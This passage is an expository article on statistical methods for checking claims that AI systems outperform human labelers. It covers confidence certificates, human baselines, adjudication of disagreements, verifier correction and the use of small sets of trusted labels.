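Adding labelers makes the reference more accurate, which raises the floor for a good system. Suppose a system is right on 95% of two-class items, each labeler is right on 80%, and all errors are independent. With five labelers, the system matches the majority vote on 89.8% of items, which is above the labelers' ceiling U of 86.3%, so it passes. With three labelers, it matches the vote on 85.6%, which is below the ceiling of 88.7%, so the same system fails. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a system is worse than people.

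### The confidence score

In practice, evaluators observe agreement rates on only N items, so Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same bound applies to the probability that it falls short by t or more.

Let L be the observed score and U the observed ceiling. The evaluator lowers the score by an allowance t₁ and raises the average agreement by an allowance t₂, choosing them so that the floor and the ceiling just meet:

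L − t₁ = √(U² + t₂).

The confidence score is then

S = 1 − e^(−2Nt₁²) − e^(−2Nt₂²).

The gap L − U can be divided between t₁ and t₂ in many ways. The paper tries a simple rule, which sets t₂ to half the gap, and a search for the division that makes S largest. A larger gap or more items raises S. If the gap is too small for the number of items, S can be negative, and the result then provides no assurance.

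S accounts only for chance variation in the items. An S of 0.99 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the system is better, because the calculation assumes that the system corrects as many mistakes as it repeats.

### Two counting tasks with known answers

To check the limits against the truth, Xu and colleagues used software that generated 100 images for each of two tasks and recorded the correct answers. Ten workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing service labeled every image. Each image contained 20 to 40 shapes, and the workers had to say which of three colors was most common in one task and which of five shapes was most common in the other. Their average accuracy was 83.6% for color and 54.2% for shape.

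The researchers also trained two object-detection models for each task, a strong one on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128. Both ceilings stayed above the labelers' average accuracy, and each model's score against the combined labels stayed below its true accuracy. The strong model's floor exceeded both ceilings when there were more than four labelers on the color task and more than six on the shape task.

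The assumptions also held. On the color task, workers were right 85.0% of the time when another worker was right, compared with 83.6% overall. On the shape task, the figures were 58.6% and 54.2%. When the combined label was wrong, both color models were always right, while the strong shape model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two shape percentages equal 17 and 11 out of 19, so they probably come from only 19 images. More importantly, the models learned from generated images, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The experiment therefore tests the assumption about the system where that assumption is most likely to hold.

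### Sentiment and sentence-pair benchmarks

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to two language datasets without known true labels. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains texts labeled by how positive or negative they are, in versions with two and five classes. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The systems date from 2020 or earlier and are far behind current language models, so the results are now useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

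| | SST, five classes | SST, two classes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,210 | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| Labelers per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ceiling U | 79.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Tighter ceiling Uₑ | 66.0% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Second-best system listed | 55.5% (BERT-large) | 94.9% (BERT-large) | 89.9% (an early OpenAI model) |
| Best system listed | 59.1% (a RoBERTa variant) | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

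On the five-class version of SST, no system came near either ceiling. On the two-class version, BERT-large was above the tighter ceiling, but by so little that its confidence score was negative. StructBERT was above both ceilings, but with a confidence of only 0.62. The SNLI test set is more than five times as large, which helped raise confidence to 0.93 for OpenAI's early model and 0.9999 for SemBERT.

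All of these confidence scores use the tighter ceiling. With the guaranteed ceiling, the same formula gives StructBERT a negative confidence and SemBERT about 0.7, and the OpenAI model no longer passes. The tighter ceiling may still be reasonable here, because the labelers came from a large and diverse pool, according to the 2023 version. It is sound if labelers were assigned to items at random.

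The floor is less secure, because the paper doesn't test whether these systems correct as many labeling mistakes as they repeat. Suppose 5% of the two-class SST reference labels are wrong and StructBERT is right on only 15% of those items. Scoring against those labels would count 4.25 points of wrong answers as right and 0.75 points of right answers as wrong, so StructBERT's true accuracy would be 93.6%, below both ceilings.

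### How a worse system can pass

The 2023 version has the same results as the 2021 version but makes a slightly weaker assumption about the system. The system no longer has to be more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one, only at least as likely. Xu and colleagues call the new assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it.

Random guessing satisfies the assumption because a guesser has no tendency to repeat people's mistakes, but a system trained to imitate people may well have that tendency. With two classes, the system has to be right on at least half of the items where the reference is wrong, and on those items it would have learned the wrong answer from human labels. The reward model in Land's audit matched 78% of the wrong benchmark labels, so it was right on at most 22% of those items and fails the condition.

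When this assumption fails, the method can certify a system that is worse than its labelers. Suppose five labelers are always right on 80% of two-class items. The other 20% are trick questions, and each labeler independently has a 20% chance of getting each one right. A system trained on many such labels always gives the popular answer.

The system is right on 80% of items and the average labeler on 84%. But the system matches the labelers' majority vote on 98.8% of items, which is above both the guaranteed ceiling U (97.4%) and the tighter ceiling Uₑ (96.7%). With 10,000 items, Uₑ gives a confidence score of about 0.96 for the false conclusion that the system is better than the average labeler. With 50,000 items, even U gives a score above 0.99.

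The labelers in this example are equally accurate and their successes are positively correlated, so both upper bounds are correct. The error comes entirely from the lower bound, because the system repeats every mistake in the reference.

### Which humans the system has to beat

Even a correct certificate may establish less than the word "superhuman" suggests, because the ceiling applies to the *average labeler*, meaning a person picked at random from the group. If five labelers are each right on 80% of items, with independent errors, their majority vote is right on 94.2%. A program that copies the vote is therefore more accurate than the average labeler, and it easily passes the test because it scores 100% against the reference. But counting the labelers' votes would give the same answers without the program.

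The comparison becomes harder when one labeler stands out. Suppose one labeler is right on 95% of two-class items and four others are each right on 75%, with independent errors. Their average accuracy is 79%, and their majority vote is right on 93.9% of items. A system with 90% accuracy is better than the average but worse than the vote and the best labeler. Whether it is "better than its labelers" depends on what it would replace. If each item would otherwise go to one randomly chosen labeler, the average is the right comparison. If the organization already collects five labels and takes a vote, the system has to beat the vote.

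An evaluator could extend the ceiling to panels by dividing 15 labelers into three groups of five and treating each group's vote as one annotator. If the labelers are independent and each is 80% accurate, the panels' votes agree with each other on 89.1% of items, so U for a panel is 96.3%. The vote of all 15 is right on 99.6% of items, so a perfect system would score 99.6% against it and pass. However, few datasets have 15 labels per item, and the system would still have to correct as many of the 15-labeler vote's mistakes as it repeats.

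An expert panel is a different comparator, since its members may know things that no number of ordinary labelers would discover by voting. But *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when a dataset's items have no clear answers and the true answers vary widely, an expert may score little better than a random labeler. Beating an expert's score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence of expertise.

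Published claims that a system beats humans have used very different human baselines. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined benchmarks on which language systems had outscored people. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, mostly measured human performance by majority vote, but it averaged individuals' scores on a word-sense task. SQuAD1.1, a reading comprehension test, compared one arbitrary person's answers with those of the others, which probably underestimated human performance. IBM's chess and quiz-show systems played against champions.

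People and systems were also often tested under unequal conditions. At the time, the best systems were ahead of people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set that the systems answered. On another of the six, the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' large lead. If so, the systems beat people who had little reason to try hard, which is a weaker result than beating people who did their best.

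A system can be good enough to replace its labelers without being better than them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human labelers. The test needs at least three labelers and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one labeler at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining labelers. The model wins against a person if its result is significantly better than the person's result minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

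On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompting method. These results depended heavily on the allowance, ε. The recommended values are 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, but with ε below 0.05, every model examined failed on all but one dataset. Most of the passes therefore show that a model is good enough for its price, not that it is more accurate than people.

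Calderon and colleagues also prove that, on classification tasks, a model that always gives the labelers' majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure. A model gains nothing by being right when most of the labelers are wrong, and it can fail the test if this happens often. For claims that a model outperforms people, they therefore recommend a different version of the test, which sets ε to zero and replaces the other labelers' answers with known correct ones.

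That version counts how many people the model beats, which can be more informative than comparing the model with their average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

### Checking the assumption with true labels

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail on some tasks, for instance if a group of annotators colludes, and they recommend collecting a few true labels as a check. This is sensible, but the certificate then no longer depends on human agreement alone. The check can also take more than a few labels, because the assumption about the system concerns only items where the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on one item in 20, then 200 randomly chosen items with true labels will include only about ten of these. If the system is right on seven of the ten,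 the 95% confidence interval for its real rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether it corrects more mistakes than it repeats.

Reviewing only the items where the system disagrees with the reference would require fewer true labels, but like discrepant resolution, it would miss every reference error that the system also makes. To find 100 items with a wrong reference label by random sampling, evaluators would need about 2,000 true labels, which would be enough to measure the accuracy of the system and the labelers directly.

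## How much does a small set of trusted labels help?

Comparing a system directly with a labeler takes far fewer true labels than checking the certificate's assumption. Where the two give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item has no effect on the difference between their accuracies. The accuracy gap is therefore

(share of items that only the system gets right) − (share that only the labeler gets right),

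and all of these items are among the disagreements. The evaluator needs *trusted labels*, meaning labels from a source better than the ordinary labelers, only for those.

Suppose a system and a labeler each assign one of several possible labels to the same 1,000 items and disagree on 150. Adjudicators decide the right answer for each of those 150 and find that the system is right on 95, the labeler on 40 and neither on 15. The system is more accurate by (95 − 40)/1,000, or 5.5 percentage points.

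McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 135 items that only one of them gets right would be like a coin toss, and the statistic

z = (95 − 40)/√(95 + 40) = 4.7

would rarely be above 2 or below −2. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 8 points. None of this assumes that errors are independent, because mistakes that the system and the labeler share cancel out.

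### What the disagreements leave open

The 150 reviewed items do not show how accurate either annotator is. If both are right on all 850 agreed items, the system's accuracy is 94.5% and the labeler's is 89%. If both are wrong on 100 of those items, the figures are 84.5% and 79%. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two language models gave the same answer to 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 13 of those shared answers were wrong. An adjudicator who saw only the 64 disagreements would miss all 13 errors.

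An evaluator who knows one annotator's accuracy can work out another's by labeling only the items on which the two disagree. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compared an old and an updated neural network for detecting an irregular heart rhythm in 4,302 recordings from implanted monitors. The networks disagreed on 307 recordings, and experts reviewed only those. The researchers took the old network's specificity (72.7%) and the prevalence (61.5%) from an earlier study and added the improvement found in the reviewed recordings. The updated network's estimated specificity was 87.5%, compared with 88.9% on a separate set of 1,372 recordings that experts labeled in full.

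That match is limited reassurance, because the differences between the datasets in the old network's specificity and in the size of the improvement nearly canceled. On the fully labeled set, the old network's specificity was 81.4%, so the improvement was 7.5 points, about half of the 14.8 points in the first dataset. The updated network did better in both datasets, but its estimated specificity depends on figures that may not carry over from one group of patients to another.

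Trusted labels for the items on which two classifiers disagree can show which is more accurate, but they may not settle a comparison on other measures, such as F1. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Classifiers Q and C both label three items positive and four negative. Q labels the other three positive and C labels them negative. Only one of those three is truly positive, so C is 10 points more accurate. The remaining three positives are among the items on which the classifiers agree, so a review of disagreements would not find them. Q has the higher F1 (0.20 against 0) if both classifiers labeled those three positives negative, and C does (0.86 against 0.80) if both labeled them positive.

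Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then examined 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 items. Labeling the items on which the two classifiers disagreed, about 55 per pair, was enough to choose a classifier whose F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's in 79% of cases. Settling every choice meant also labeling some items on which they agreed, and took about 75 labels per pair. For some measures the agreed items matter even more. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports that labeling every item on which candidate models disagreed identified the most accurate one in all 108 test conditions. The same method never identified the best model on AUGRC, a measure that also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

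### Choosing and reviewing the disagreements

When a dataset has more disagreements than experts can review, they can review a random sample, as long as every disagreement has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose 10,000 items include 1,500 disagreements, and experts review 300 of these at random. Only the system is right on 190 of them, and only the labeler is right on 80. The estimated gap is 0.15 × (190 − 80)/300, again 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the experts instead chose their 300 items at random from all 10,000, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and they would need about 2,200 reviews to match the precision of the sample of disagreements.

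If experts are more likely to review some disagreements than others, the evaluator has to weight each reviewed item by one over its probability of selection. Weighting can't correct the estimate if some disagreements had no chance of selection, as when researchers review only the labels that one model disputes.

Adjudicators make mistakes too, and disagreements tend to be harder than other items. In a two-class task, if adjudicators pick the wrong side at the same rate e whichever side is right, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 10% would shrink a gap of 5.5 points to 4.4 but not reverse the ranking.

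One-sided mistakes are more dangerous. In the 1,000-item example, adjudicators who share a misconception with the labeler might wrongly side with the labeler on 40 of the 95 items that only the system got right. The system would then win 55 items to the labeler's 80, and would look 2.5 points worse instead of 5.5 points better. Adjudicators who see the system's answer along with a fluent explanation might instead favor the system. If they accepted its answer on 20 of the 40 items that only the labeler got right, and on all 15 that neither did, the system's apparent lead would double to 11 points.

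Hiding which answer came from the system prevents open favoritism. Having adjudicators work out their own answer before they see the system's or the labelers' is safer still, because a persuasive wrong answer can mislead people even when they don't know its source. Neither precaution helps when adjudicators and labelers share a misconception, so the evaluator then needs adjudicators with different training or better information.

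### Correcting for a fallible verifier

If evaluators know how often a verifier errs, they can use the earlier correction,

θ = (r − α)/(s − α),

where r is the share of a system's answers that the verifier marks right, and s and α are the shares of right and wrong answers that it accepts. Trusted labels provide estimates of s and α. If a verifier marks 87.5% of the answers right, and accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the system's accuracy is 0.675/0.75, or 90%.

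For a strong system, this result depends much more on s than on α, because most of the system's answers are right. If s were 93%, θ would be 92.5%. If α were 25%, which is a bigger error, θ would be 89.3%. In general, a small error in s changes θ by θ/(s − α) times that error, here 1.2, while a small error in α changes θ by (1 − θ)/(s − α) times that error, here 0.13.

When s and α are the same for the system and the labeler, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − α, so the ranking is preserved. But a verifier who shares the labeler's misconceptions will accept more of the labeler's wrong answers than the system's. Suppose the system is right on 92% of items and the labeler on 88%. The verifier accepts 95% of right answers from either, 10% of the system's wrong answers and 60% of the labeler's. The verifier then marks 88.2% of the system's answers right and 90.8% of the labeler's,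 which reverses the ranking. Evaluators therefore need to estimate s and α separately for the system and the labeler.

Estimating these values uses up labels that could have measured accuracy directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[r(1 − r)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀]/(s − α)²,

where the verifier judges M answers, and trusted labels cover n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones. In the 90% example, with 10,000 judged answers and 100 trusted labels of each kind, the standard error is 2.7 points. Spending the same 200 labels on a random sample of the system's answers would give 2.1 points, without any verifier. Having the verifier judge more answers shrinks only the first term.

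The study tested 56 pairings in which one language model checked another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Only six pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed, even with the best possible division of labels between right and wrong answers. None would have done so on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The most efficient pairing was GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but using its checks would have required four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. Direct checks worked well with 200 labels, divided among groups of answers with similar stated confidence in proportion to each group's size. The typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was then 2.5 percentage points.

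### Adding expert labels to part of a sample

Many projects have automated labels for every item, ordinary human labels for a sample, and expert labels for a small part of that sample. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine all three. A statistical model first predicts the expert's label for each sampled item from its human and automated labels. Where an expert did review the item, the method corrects the prediction:

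corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction)/ρ.

Here ρ is the item's known chance of reaching an expert, so a reviewed item with a 5% chance counts as 20 similar ones. A second correction of the same kind extends the results from the sample to the whole dataset. Because items are selected at random with known chances, the corrected labels are right on average even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions only reduce the noise.

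In simulations with 50,000 items, Chew and Williams estimated how strongly one characteristic of the items predicted the true label. Two people labeled a random tenth of the items, and experts reviewed a quarter of those, favoring items on which the two people disagreed. The estimate's typical error was 10% lower than with the expert labels alone, and 17% lower when the human labels were more reliable. There was almost no gain when the human labels were very noisy and experts reviewed fewer items. When Chew and Williams treated the two people's majority label as the truth, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value, because both people tended to err on the same hard items.

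The method also works for simple averages, so evaluators could use it to estimate a system's accuracy, provided experts also review some of the agreed items. In the 1,000-item example, suppose adjudicators also review a random 85 of the 850 agreed items and find the shared answer wrong on four. Since they reviewed one in ten, this implies that about 40 of the 850 shared answers are wrong. The system's accuracy is then about 90.5% and the labeler's about 85%, each with a standard error of about 2 points, and the gap is still 5.5 points.

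The experts' mistakes carry over into the result. In one simulation, experts mislabeled 5% of items on average, and more often those that scored high on the characteristic of interest. The 95% intervals then contained the true value only 78% of the time.

### Calibrating a panel of language-model judges

With trusted labels, evaluators can measure each judge's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from how often the judges on a panel agree. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, 75 trusted labels give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, whether or not the judges share errors.

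Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested whether evaluators should keep a whole panel of judges or only its most accurate members. On four benchmarks, panels of 38 to 174 judges chose the better of two answers. Li used trusted labels to weight the judges and then to fit a curve that converts the panel's combined score into a probability. Li measured log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300. With fewer than about 30 labels, the curve did not work well.

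These results look too good. On JudgeBench, another of the four benchmarks, the full panel was wrong on 26% of items before calibration. After calibration, its log loss was 0.016. An item's loss is at least 0.69 whenever the right answer gets a probability below one half, so the calibrated panel can have favored the wrong answer on at most 2.3% of items. A curve that only rescales the panel's score could hardly correct so many mistakes, unless nearly all the right answers had the same code, which the curve could learn without the judges. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figure of 75 labels is a poor guide for planning an evaluation.

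### Anchoring a latent-class model

Trusted labels can also help match the classes in a latent-class model to the true classes. For an item with a known true label, the likelihood includes only the term for that class, and the E-step gives that class a probability of 1. Albert and Dodd's proposal to give some patients a gold-standard test works this way. Fixing the known labels during estimation has a more lasting effect than using them only to set starting values, as researchers did with 400 labels in the GitHub study, because EM can move away from its starting values.

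*Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, shows why latent-truth models need some trusted labels. The researchers fitted three models to five test results from each of 220 adults in Ghana, without a gold standard. One model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, and the other two allowed for different kinds of shared errors. All three fitted about equally well, with chi-squared statistics of 12.8, 13.2 and 12.4. The researchers also ran simulations in which none, 20% or 50% of the patients had a gold-standard result. Without any gold-standard results, the models could fail to recover the tests' real accuracy even with 1,000 patients, especially when the disease was rare.

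A few trusted labels can settle a question that ordinary labels cannot, however many there are. The two accounts in the earlier two-verdict example predict the same labels, but they differ on how often the system is right when it and one labeler outvote the other. The system is right on 95% of these items if errors are independent, and on 50% if it shares the labelers' errors. If the evaluator gets trusted labels for 20 of these items, chosen at random, the system should be right on about 19 under the first account and about 10 under the second.

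Evaluators can test conditional independence by checking whether the system errs more often on items that the labeler got wrong. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of items and the labeler on 20%, whatever the true class. In 500 random items with trusted labels, the system makes about 25 mistakes. If errors are independent, about five of these fall among the labeler's 100 mistakes, and 12 or more would be unlikely by chance. With only 100 trusted labels, the system makes about five mistakes, too few for a useful test.

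Trusted labels may also be too few to correct the model. If 200 items have them and 10,000 don't, the likelihood mostly reflects the 10,000, and a model that wrongly assumes labelers make errors independently may fit those items well and the 200 poorly. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some trusted labels out of the model and comparing its accuracy estimates with the accuracy measured on those labels.

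### Where trusted labels come from

A later outcome, such as a biopsy result or a loan default, doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted the item. But outcomes may be available only for selected items. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they suspect have cancer, the results reveal little about the cancers doctors overlook, which are the cases where a system might do better. The evaluator would also need to follow up a random sample of the other patients.

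If a question has a set procedure, someone can recompute the answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) recomputed answers for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the original labels, and scripts had done the arithmetic. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recomputed the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing those labels. Usually at least four runs had to agree, and this process produced 887 new labels. For 286 questions (27% of the test set), the new label differed from the original by more than 5% or marked the question as unanswerable. One of the original scripts, for example, had counted part of a coma scale twice.

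Physicians then worked out their own answers to 50 of the most disputed items. They agreed with the recomputed label on 37 and with the original on 10. Four leading models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels, which Ye and colleagues estimate is 16 to 23 points too low. The physicians' answers are strong evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, but how much those labels lowered the scores is less certain. Only one physician reviewed each of the 50 items, and the other new labels are based on five runs of a single model, Gemini. If the tested models misapply a scoring rule in the same way, they would match Gemini's mistakes and score too high against the new labels.

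The researchers also tested whether a system can inherit errors from its training labels by training two copies of a small model otherwise identically, one on the original labels and one on the recomputed ones. On the 50 items with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the original labels was right 38.4% of the time, and the other copy was right 51.9% of the time. The faulty labels came from GPT-4 and scripts, but systematic mistakes by human labelers could plausibly have the same effect.

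In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to rely on a labeler to judge whether it is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

For many other tasks, the best available source of trusted labels is a panel of experts. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three senior specialists diagnosed emergency intensive care patients from their records. They did not see the models' answers, so those answers could not influence them. A wider group of specialists settled the cases on which the three disagreed. Kappa among the three was 0.82, but they could still share errors. The reason to trust them over ordinary labelers is their experience.

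### When nobody can give the full answer

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but a specialist may still be able to rule out an answer. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate a system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different field. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer.

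When the specialist says no, the option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A system with the right answer never chooses it, and a system with a wrong answer chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

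A judgment that only rules out one option carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n ordinary trusted labels, the evaluator needs n(1 + (K − 2)/A) such judgments, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. This is about 3.4 times as many for a system with 85% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 times as many for one with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions. Tests by Yin and colleagues show this difference. With 300 ruled-out options on medical exam questions, the estimate averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's score on the full set. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it averaged 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels.

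Researchers can use the same judgments to compare a system with labelers who attempt the full question. If a labeler chooses the ruled-out option on 7% of four-option questions and the system does so on 5%, the system is 3 × 2 = 6 percentage points more accurate.

Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies the effect of the specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the ruled-out options are actually the right answer, the estimate for the system with 85% accuracy falls to about 80%. Yin and colleagues generated their specialists' judgments from the known answers, so the judgments contained no such mistakes, but real specialists might make them.
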